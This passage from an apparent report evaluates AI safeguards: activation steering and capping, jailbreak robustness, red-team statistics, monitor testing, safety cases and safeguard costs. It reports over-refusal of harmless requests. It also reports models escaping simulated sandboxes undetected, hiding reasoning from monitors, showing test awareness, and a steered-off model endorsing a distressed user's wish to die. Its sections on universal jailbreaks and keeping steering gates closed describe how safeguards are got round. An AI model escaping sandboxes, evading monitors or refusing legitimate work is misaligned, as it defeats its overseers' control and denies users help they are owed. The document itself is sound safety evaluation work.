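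The researchers tested this on three small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On 2,000 prompts held back for testing, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's unsafe final answers fell from 360 to 203, and its unsafe reasoning traces from 354 to 197. It kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three capability tests. MiMo-7B's unsafe reasoning traces fell further, from 237 to 54, but it lost more capability.

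The researchers also switched the gates off and applied all twenty directions to every prompt. This lowered the 7B model's unsafe rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 40 when the gates were on. For a 1.5B model, the reduction shrank from 45 points to 5. All these figures are multiples of five, so the test set was probably tiny, but the results suggest that steering works less well when it ignores what the user has asked.

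Another of their variants applied the shift over a stretch of tokens instead of once. It sometimes made the 7B model write degenerate text, which still got a good safety score because gibberish is harmless. A lab that looked only at the safety score would have counted this as a success.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates a chatbot's usual persona from the other characters it can play. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They then computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations for fully role-playing answers from the average when the model answered as itself.

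Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. Coding and writing tasks kept them there, but therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness pulled them away, even when the user was not attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues therefore set a floor under the projection, a method they call activation capping:

h → h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the projection and τ is the floor. With the politeness direction from the earlier example and τ = 0.5, the activations (2, 3, 1) have a projection of −1.2, which is 1.7 below the floor. Capping moves them by 1.7 along v, to (3.02, 1.64, 1). If the projection had been 0.9, capping would have left them unchanged because 0.9 is above the floor.

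The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The best settings applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss in performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

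A 60% cut is a good result for such a simple method, but without steering, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Roughly a quarter to a third would still work after that cut, which is far too many if the harm is a biological weapon. The result is probably also a little inflated, because the researchers chose the settings by their scores on these same tests. They did not test any frontier or reasoning models, and they call putting capping into production an open challenge.

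Capping looks more promising for users in distress. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually began to present itself as having a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, Llama identified the signs of serious distress and suggested seeking out other people. Capping improved the reply, whereas a classifier that ended the conversation would have cut off someone who needed help.

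The floor that worked best is near the level of the model's average normal answer, so the cap must shift many ordinary answers too.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. English was the only one in which the model's default state lay above the floor set from English data. In the other 30, the cap would alter that default state, most of all in languages with little training text. The axes also point in different directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one and the Swahili axis scored 0.38.

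Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether capping makes answers in those languages worse. Some of the shift might help, since models are easier to jailbreak in those languages. When the team steered towards the assistant end of the axis in nine languages, the share of harmful requests that got useful help fell from 51% to 23% at the highest strength. The English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. So the direction seems to transfer fairly well between languages, but the floor has to be set again for each one.

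### Steering errors leave no flag

Steering's errors are harder to detect than a classifier's. When a classifier wrongly blocks a request, the user sees a refusal and the lab logs it, so staff can read a sample of the logged refusals and estimate how many were mistakes. When steering makes an answer slightly worse, the user still gets an answer but has no unsteered version to compare it with, and the lab has no list of suspect exchanges to review.

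At the hypothetical lab with 200 billion exchanges a year, a classifier that flags 0.05% of exchanges would interrupt 100 million, and the lab could find every one. Steering that spoils the answer in 0.5% of exchanges would affect a billion, scattered through all of the lab's traffic. Each spoiled answer may do less harm than a mistaken interruption, since a vague answer is usually more useful than a refusal. But the lab can't easily tell whether steering spoils 0.5% of answers, 0.05% or none.

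Part of the problem is that a model's answers vary even without steering. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests steering against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or document that an agent will read. When *CounterSteer* simply reran identical harmless prompts, a judge rated only 40% to 64% of the new answers equivalent to the old ones. Most of the damage measured under steering was therefore ordinary variation in wording.

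Some of steering's drop in performance on harmless tasks was real. It still scored about 7 to 9 percentage points lower on them than other defenses that alter the agent's context, and composed prose suffered more than structured commands. Filters could do much worse, and those that flagged too much deleted every clean webpage in the test. On the more capable models, no other defense did better against attacks without losing several times as much performance on harmless tasks. *CounterSteer* makes a reasonable case that steering is competitive for agents that read untrusted webpages.

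### Side effects on other behaviour

A direction that changes one behaviour usually changes others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured this with five steering methods on three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered one behaviour at a time and checked the rest on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is:

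entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

The average covers every dataset that doesn't measure the steered behaviour. Squaring the changes stops an improvement on one dataset from cancelling a decline on another.

Reasoning ability hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, were the most fragile, with declines of up to 76%. The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. In one configuration, it left Llama partly jailbroken and much more biased, despite the use of conditional steering to limit side effects.

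Conditional steering helped overall. For harmfulness, it was as effective as unrestricted steering and had fewer side effects. It worked badly for bias, probably because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones, so the gate triggered steering too often. It would probably also work badly for any other harm whose prompts resemble normal traffic.

For harmfulness, Siu and colleagues steered the models towards answering dangerous requests, which increased flattery. A safeguard would steer towards refusal, which might have different side effects. They steered bias and hallucination in the direction a lab would want, so those results apply more directly.

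The pattern also makes the Assistant Axis results less reassuring. Three of the four tests measure knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, which are close to the abilities that steering disturbs least. Only the emotional intelligence test measures anything close to the social behaviours, and it has just 171 problems.

### Steering and jailbreaks

Labs might also steer a model to refuse less often. Safety training often leads models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to reduce this over-refusal. They built each steering direction to preserve refusals of harmful requests, then tested whether the models still refused those requests when they added a jailbreak. The results below are for the difference-in-means method, and higher scores are better throughout.

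| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% | 55% → 48% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% | 62% → 59% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% | 49% → 50% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% | 29% → 29% |

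Safety under jailbreaks fell in all twenty combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. Llama 8B's safety score fell from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests, but it halved under jailbreaks. Someone who tested only plain requests might well have accepted the 4-point drop in return for fewer needless refusals.

This is strong evidence against using steering to loosen a model's refusals without adversarial testing. It is weaker evidence about steering in the safer direction, which Goyal and Daumé did not test. They also used small models, and frontier labs protect their own models with classifiers that would catch some of the additional jailbreaks.

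An attacker may be able to get around gated steering by keeping the gate closed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared no defense, fixed steering and three kinds of gated or input-dependent steering on seven models. But in November 2026 Mitra added a note to the paper reporting errors in the evaluation code and withdrawing support for its experimental results, including the headline finding about attacks that write the start of the model's answer.

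The note doesn't undermine the theoretical argument. If a gate opens only when activations look different from those on harmless text, an attacker who can make them look harmless can keep it closed. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activations still look harmless. This is nearly true by definition. The practical question is how hard such attacks are to find, which the experiments were supposed to measure.

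### The record of use in production

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a frontier lab applying steering to all of a production model's traffic. GovAI's August 2026 survey of safeguards against extreme misuse maps five current practices, and steering is not one of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, summarises the company's approach as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A lab could be using steering without outsiders knowing, but labs have been fairly open about their classifiers and probes.

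The closest thing to a disclosure is in Anthropic's original system card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, which described safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which says the safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors", or a light form of fine-tuning. Users would see no notice, and their requests would not go to a different model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

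Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after what thezvi describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as a massive negative reaction. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. It is unclear from the card whether Anthropic steered any customer's request in that time. The plan also had an unusual purpose, which was to make the model less useful on certain tasks without telling the user.

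Even so, the episode is relevant to ordinary safety steering. A researcher whose request was wrongly flagged would have received a worse answer with no way of knowing why, and so would have had no reason to complain. With the visible fallback, that researcher loses at least as much help but can report the problem, which gives Anthropic a way to find its mistakes.

### What a lab would have to measure

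Before steering all traffic, a lab would need to test the exact version it plans to run, with the same layers, strength and gate. Hewitt's vectors are a good reason to test again after changing the strength or combining two directions that each passed alone. Like a probe, a direction is specific to one model, so each new model needs its own direction and tests.

The safety tests should include jailbreaks written by people who know steering is on and are trying to get around it. None of the main results for capping or the twenty-principle method come from such attacks. People should also read some of the answers, since incoherent text can get a good safety score.

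Capability is harder to test because the losses a lab cares about are small. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and steering lowers this to 69.5%. If the lab tested the steered and unsteered models on separate samples, it would need about 130,000 questions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The Assistant Axis study used 1,400 questions to test general knowledge. A lab needs far fewer questions if it asks the same ones with steering on and off, and it can run the unsteered model twice to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

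Benchmarks should cover flattery, political answers and emotional support as well as mathematics, and they should cover every language with many users. For each language, the lab can first measure how far steering moves the activations on ordinary requests. This check is quick and would have exposed the problem with the English cap.

The last test has to be on real traffic. A lab could steer a random half of conversations and compare how often users in each half rephrase a question, abandon a task or rate an answer badly. If the steering has a gate or a cap, the software can also record how far it moved the activations in each exchange. Staff could then take the harmless exchanges with the largest shifts and compare the steered answers with the unsteered model's answers. This would provide some of the information that a classifier's log does. The lab should decide beforehand how large a loss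 it would accept, because the measurements are so noisy that a small loss will be easy to explain away afterwards.

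## From test results to harm prevented: what evidence should count

A safeguard's published score is usually the share of test attacks it catches. To decide whether the safeguard is worth its drawbacks, a lab needs to know how much harm it prevents. Several steps connect catching test attacks to preventing harm, and labs hardly measure the last ones, though they measure the first ones carefully.

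### From recall to harm averted

The chain from test results to harm prevented starts with a safeguard's recall on test data, followed by its recall against attackers who adapt to it. The next links are the uplift that blocked attackers lose, the part of that uplift they could not get from another model, and the harm they would have done with that part.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a weapon, and 30 of them would succeed with its help but fail without any AI model. A classifier catches 95% of attacks in testing, which suggests that it would prevent 28.5 of the 30 successes. But real attackers rephrase and try again, and the classifier permanently stops only 60% of them. The people it stops are mostly less skilled and would have accounted for 12 of the 30 successes. If half of those 12 would happen anyway with another developer's model, the classifier prevents 6,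 or 20% of the original 30. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

Recall also applies only to the traffic a safeguard covers. While Anthropic's classifiers were switched off for its contractors, their recall on that traffic was zero, however well they did in tests. Cunningham and colleagues found during their own red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. Coverage can also be partial by design. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor for unauthorized actions can send an alert about some requests from outside programs but cannot pause them, because nothing links the requests into one conversation.

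The choice of test attacks can greatly change a monitor's measured recall. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the attacks. The monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of the attacks produced with reinforcement learning, depending on how far those attacks had been optimised. They developed every attack against other monitors, so an attacker who could practise on this one might evade it more often.

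An attack is most dangerous if it leaves the model's abilities intact. OpenAI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that left them almost unchanged. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after OpenAI's fixes it solved none, though that result applies only to this attack. The universal jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found also appeared to preserve the model's abilities.

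An attacker stopped by one model's safeguards may switch to a less protected model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four frontier models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

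If an attacker gives up on Claude and spends $58 on Grok, Anthropic's safeguards may have prevented very little. The amount depends on whether Grok can do the same task, which the price of a jailbreak does not measure. Some people will give up or attract attention before they find the model with weaker safeguards. But a lab should not count harm as prevented if another available model would have made it possible. By the same reasoning, if only one capable model is still easy to break, a safeguard on it is very valuable, because the attackers it stops have no easy alternative.

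### What a count of red-team findings can show

Anthropic's red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in its 2025 classifiers and 1 in the final design. The number found per query fell by 73%, but the size of the real improvement is much less certain.

The Poisson distribution describes how much counts of rare events vary. If a round of testing produces λ findings on average, the probability of exactly k findings is:

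P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A 95% interval excludes any λ that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

| Design | Findings | 95% interval for λ | Same interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 6.9 to 22.2 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Final design | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

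The two ranges overlap from 0.010 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries. Ranges like these can overlap a little even when the true rates differ, so estimating the ratio of the two rates directly is better. Based on these counts, the final design's true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% of the old design's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every query as an independent trial. Red-teamers sent the final design about 114 queries per hour of work, and most must have been small variations on a few ideas. One weakness can also lead to several findings. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from five independent ideas, the count should be 5, with an interval of 1.6 to 11.7. The top of that interval is about seven times the bottom, compared with about three times for a count of 13.

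The number of queries also depends on the rules of the test. For the later designs, Anthropic gave testers access that no longer used up credits, which encourages people to send more queries per idea. That lowers the success rate per query even if the classifier is no better. Anthropic also gave these testers practice questions with the grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have made them more successful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

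Hours of work are a better unit, since an attacker has to put them in too. Testers found one vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of work on the final design, which gives a confidence interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000. A cautious lab would plan for one per 310 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. That figure is still an average over all the testers, and the successful attack took only 30 hours to develop.

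### What zero findings can show

If each trial has a probability p of failure, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safety intervention has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%.

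OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo 50,319 internal coding tasks and labelled the results for misbehaviour. None was flagged at severity 4, although 42 were flagged at severity 3. By the rule above, the true rate of severity-4 behaviour could be as high as 0.006%, or one task in 17,000. At that rate, if customers ran ten million similar tasks a day, about 600 would involve severity-4 behaviour.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will face. Attackers search for the rare inputs that work, so finding no failures on random inputs is almost no evidence that the model is safe against them.

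The rate of catastrophes is even harder to measure. A lab that has gone three years without one can rule out, at this level of confidence, only rates above one a year. Showing that the yearly rate is below 0.5% would take 600 years without a catastrophe, so labs have to rely on threat models instead.

### How much a classifier adds to a well-trained model

A classifier would block fewer attacks on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra itself refuses more of them. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attacks and Sol refused 59%. If a lab adds a classifier that stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model, the share of attacks that succeed falls by 36.9 percentage points for Sol (0.9 × 41) and 7.7 points for Astra (0.9 × 8.5).

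This assumes that the classifier does as well on attacks that get past the model as on any others. It may do worse, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from one language model may hide it from another. In the worst case, the classifier's misses overlap with the model's as much as possible. Suppose the classifier catches 900 of 1,000 attacks. Sol lets 410 of the 1,000 through, and if these include all 100 that the classifier misses, the classifier stops only 310. Astra lets 85 through, and the classifier could miss all of them.

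| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past the model | 41% | 8.5% |
| Removed by a classifier with 90% recall, if failures are independent | 36.9 points | 7.7 points |
| Removed by the same classifier, if failures overlap as much as possible | 31 points | 0 points |

A classifier with 90% recall could be worth nothing to a lab with a very robust model, because the attacks it catches may all be ones the model would have refused anyway. To find out, the lab can turn blocking off, collect the attacks that succeed against the model, and measure the classifier's recall on those alone. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

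Percentage points also understate how much the classifier hinders persistent attackers. If tries are independent, an attacker facing Astra alone has an even chance of getting through after 8 tries. Adding the classifier raises that to 81, if its failures are independent of Astra's. For Sol, the number rises from between 1 and 2 to about 17. Both attackers need roughly ten times as many tries, and each failed try gives the lab another chance to notice the account. Astra's smaller percentage-point gain can also prevent as much harm as Sol's larger one if a successful attack with Astra does about five times the damage.

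OpenAI's test probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Automated attackers wrote the test prompts while trying to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's score is more credible because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. But attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often, in which case the classifier's benefit would be greater than 7.7 points.

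### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Tests on synthetic examples are the weakest evidence. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of generated prompts. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and zero errors in 80 is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 4%. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations, including discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless.

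Fixed collections of past attacks are somewhat better, since people designed those attacks to break a real model. They are easy to rerun and good for checking that an update hasn't made old attacks work again. But developers can tune a safeguard to the collection, and real attackers can try new attacks.

Red-teaming adds opponents who adapt. Human testers find unexpected tricks, while automated attackers can try far more combinations. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It reported 200,000 for one part of its work on Astra, counting only the computation used by the model under attack. These figures measure effort, and a large effort can still miss weaknesses, as AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6 showed.

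For common harms and side effects, evidence from real traffic is more useful. In deployment simulation, a lab takes past conversations with its old model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, and the estimated rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A lab could use this method to compare replies with steering on and off before any customer sees them.

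Agents are hard to test in simulation because the model may notice that its surroundings are not real. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer serious flags than its predecessor in the same kind of simulation. The reduction was about the same when OpenAI excluded every task in which a model had shown such awareness. This is reassuring, but a model can be aware of a test without writing it down.

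A shadow deployment runs the safeguard on live traffic without letting it block anything. This is the best way to measure the safeguard's compute use and flag rate before it can inconvenience users. Anthropic did this for a month with its final classifier design. Shadow deployment reveals little about recall, because nobody knows which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. It also cannot show how attackers will respond to being blocked.

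Outside testers are valuable because they did not build the safeguard and have less reason to want it to pass. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Having both figures is useful to a lab because recall alone does not show how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. The results of outside testing still depend on who does it. Four private companies found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but another team using different methods might have found one.

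Production incidents involve real consequences, so they deserve the most weight when they are available. A lab can replay an incident and check whether a safeguard would have stopped it. OpenAI did this for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test in which its production safeguards were not fully on. It concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had built them before the incident, so it could not have tailored them to that case. But the agents might have tried another route if a safeguard had blocked the first. Incident data also covers only the harm that somebody noticed, and labs should not wait for a catastrophe to get better data.

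This ranking of evidence depends on the type of harm. For damaging replies to distressed users, a month of real traffic is better evidence than any amount of red-teaming. For biological weapons, ordinary traffic contains so few serious attempts that skilled outside red-teamers provide the best evidence a lab is likely to get.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, or that red-teaming shows its safeguards are strong enough. The second argument is incomplete because red-teaming shows how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, and the paper notes that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall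 risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to connect test results to harm. The developer first estimates the risk without its model, using the time it takes to cause the harm and the number of novices willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with an unprotected model and uses red-team results to work out how far the safeguards reduce it. The risk added by deployment is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without the model, measured for example in expected deaths per year.

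Suppose building a weapon takes 2,000 hours of work without a model and 800 hours with an unprotected one. Each year 100 people would be willing to spend 800 hours, 40 of them would spend 1,100, and 10 would spend 2,000. If 5% of those who put in the hours succeed, there are 0.5 successes a year without the model and 5 with the unprotected model. Suppose safeguards then force each attacker to spend 300 hours finding a jailbreak. The total rises to 1,100 hours, 40 people continue, and 2 succeed. The safeguards prevent 3 successes a year, but there are still 1.5 more than there would be without the model.

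In this calculation, a safeguard's benefit comes from the people who give up because of the extra time, so a large improvement in a test can prevent very little harm. AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Seven more hours would add less than 1% to an 800-hour project. A novice would probably take much longer than AISI's experts and might have an account closed along the way, so the real obstacle is larger. A lab has to estimate how much larger, which it can't do from the red-team result alone.

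Attackers may also not need the full 300 hours. If one attacker publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the lab fixes it. And if a competitor's equally capable model takes only an afternoon to break, attackers can use that model instead. The 5 successes would then happen even if the lab's model didn't exist, so the lab's safeguards would prevent none of them. A developer should therefore include other available models when it estimates the risk that already exists.

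Each figure in such a case needs its own justification. Griffin and colleagues argue that a monitor's miss rate is evidence about real use only if the developer can explain why the test attacks resemble the behaviour the monitor will face, or are harder to catch. They consider making this argument convincingly an open problem. Outsiders can rarely check the whole argument. For example, OpenAI's published account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers.

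### Evidence goes out of date

AISI's testing also shows why a good result for one model may not hold for the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments meant to limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes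 that required the most complicated actions.

Monitors that also read a model's written reasoning have an advantage, but models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Without visible working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

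A monitor's recall can fall when the model it monitors changes, even if the monitor stays the same. A lab that measured 95% recall on last year's model has to measure it again on this year's, using attacks that the new model generates.

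## What an always-on safeguard costs

A lab can measure most of a safeguard's costs more easily than the harm it prevents. The exception is the loss to people whose legitimate requests the safeguard blocks, which is hard to estimate and, under some reasonable assumptions, larger than all the other costs combined.

### The five terms

The yearly cost of a safeguard that runs on all traffic is:

C = kB + N × (t·w + q + f·u) + S

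| Term | What it covers | How a lab can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| kB | Extra compute: yearly inference spending B, times the fraction k that the safeguard adds | Compare computing bills with the safeguard on and off |
| N·t·w | Delay: N exchanges a year, each t seconds slower, at w dollars per second | Time the same requests with and without the safeguard |
| N·q | Lost capability: the average fall in an answer's value when the safeguard alters it | Give the safeguard to a random half of traffic and compare |
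| N·f·u | Blocked or downgraded legitimate use: a share f of exchanges, at an average loss of u dollars | Review a sample of logged blocks to find f, and estimate u |
| S | Engineers and reviewers | Read it off the payroll |

The computing bill understates the first term when chips are scarce, because the lab could have used the same chips to serve paying customers.

The example lab spends $10 billion a year on inference and handles 200 billion exchanges, so an average exchange costs it 5 cents. Suppose it is choosing between a probe cascade and separate classifiers like Anthropic's 2025 design, and that each has the overhead Anthropic measured for it. Assume for now that neither adds delay, that each wrongly blocked exchange costs the user 10 cents, and that staff cost $50 million either way.

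| | Probe cascade | 2025-style classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 1%, or $100 million | 23.7%, or $2.37 billion |
| Lost capability | $0 | $0 |
| Blocked legitimate use | 0.05%, or 100 million exchanges: $10 million | 0.38%, or 760 million exchanges: $76 million |
| Staff | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $160 million | about $2.5 billion |

Compute accounts for nearly all of the difference. Using Anthropic's later figure of 0.073% for the 2025 design's flag rate would reduce the total only to $2.43 billion.

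Lost capability is zero here because a classifier or probe affects only the answers it flags. If steering spoiled 0.5% of answers, and each spoiled answer cost 10 cents, the loss would be $100 million a year. At 0.05%, it would be $10 million.

### Compute in a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a cascade's overhead as:

k = k₁ + e × k₂

Here k₁ and k₂ are the overheads of the two stages, and e is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. The real overheads are confidential, so the researchers assume, for illustration, that a simple probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and that a separate classifier uses 9% or 25%, depending on its size. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, as in Anthropic's final design, the cascade's overhead is 0.6% with the smaller classifier and 1.5% with the larger. Anthropic reports an overhead of 1%, which is between the two.

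The second stage uses most of the compute in such a cascade, so the lab controls its bill mainly by setting the probe's threshold. If the second stage is the larger classifier, each additional percentage point of traffic that the probe sends to it costs the example lab $25 million a year. A lab can therefore calculate how much a more sensitive probe would cost before changing the threshold.

### Measured delays

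The wait is longest when the checks and the model run one after another. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total as:

L = T(prompt filter) + T(model) + T(response filter) + 2 × T(network)

Suppose a lab runs one filter on the prompt and another on the finished answer. Each filter takes 50 milliseconds (ms) plus 10 ms for the network call, and the model takes 5 seconds to write the answer. The user sees nothing for 5.12 seconds, whereas a streamed answer would have started almost at once. The filters add only 120 ms, and the rest of the wait comes from holding the answer back until it is complete. A lab can avoid most of the wait by running the input filter alongside the model and scoring the answer as the model writes it. A separate output classifier still lags slightly behind the model, while a probe can score each token as the model generates it.

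*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports timings for separate classifiers and probes on the same consumer graphics card. *RealGuard* (2026) reports timings for a classifier in three sizes, *Protect* (2025) for a filter for company systems, and *ADTGuard* (2026) for a safeguard that checks every token the model writes.

| Design | Delay | Source |
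|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
| Separate classifiers, 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 29, 50 and 68 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Company filter, text and images | 65 and 107 ms (medians) | *Protect* |
| Probe on a model run only for the check | 16–26 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
| Probe that shares the main model's computation | 4 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
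| Check on every generated token | 2.3 ms per token | *ADTGuard* |

The models in these tests were far smaller than those a frontier lab serves, so the latency ratios are more useful than the absolute times. The ratios are consistent with *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), in which using a probe on the serving model was more than twice as fast as running even a small separate classifier first.

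Average latency also doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are. A lightweight filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 ms on average, but one request in a hundred took 326 ms or longer. An agent that makes 100 calls to such a filter has about a 63% chance of at least one wait that long.

If users' time is worth $30 an hour, a 70 ms delay on every exchange costs the example lab's users $117 million a year. A cascade that adds 4 ms to every exchange and another 70 ms to 5.5% of them costs users $13 million a year in delay. Including that would raise the cascade's total cost from $160 million to $173 million. These estimates are probably too high, since few people notice a 70 ms delay.

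A delay on every token adds up faster. At 2.3 ms per token, a 500-token answer finishes 1.15 seconds later, which at the same hourly rate comes to $1.9 billion a year. People reading a streamed answer would lose much less, because the text usually appears faster than they can read it. The delay matters more for agents, which have to wait for a complete command before running it.

A lab can also run its slowest checks on only some conversations, as OpenAI does by sending selected ones to its safety reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user continues. Labs can also delay written explanations. In *RealGuard*, producing one took another 218 to 245 ms, several times as long as the classification itself. *Protect* avoids holding up the verdict by sending it first and the explanation afterwards.

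### The price of a wrongly blocked exchange

If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, 10 cents covers 12 seconds, roughly enough to rephrase a question. That is a reasonable guess at the cost of wrongly blocking somebody who asks about homework, but it is much too low for an engineer who loses half an hour or a company whose agent stops in the middle of a long task. If 1% of wrongly blocked exchanges cost $50 each and the rest cost 10 cents, the average cost is about 60 cents.

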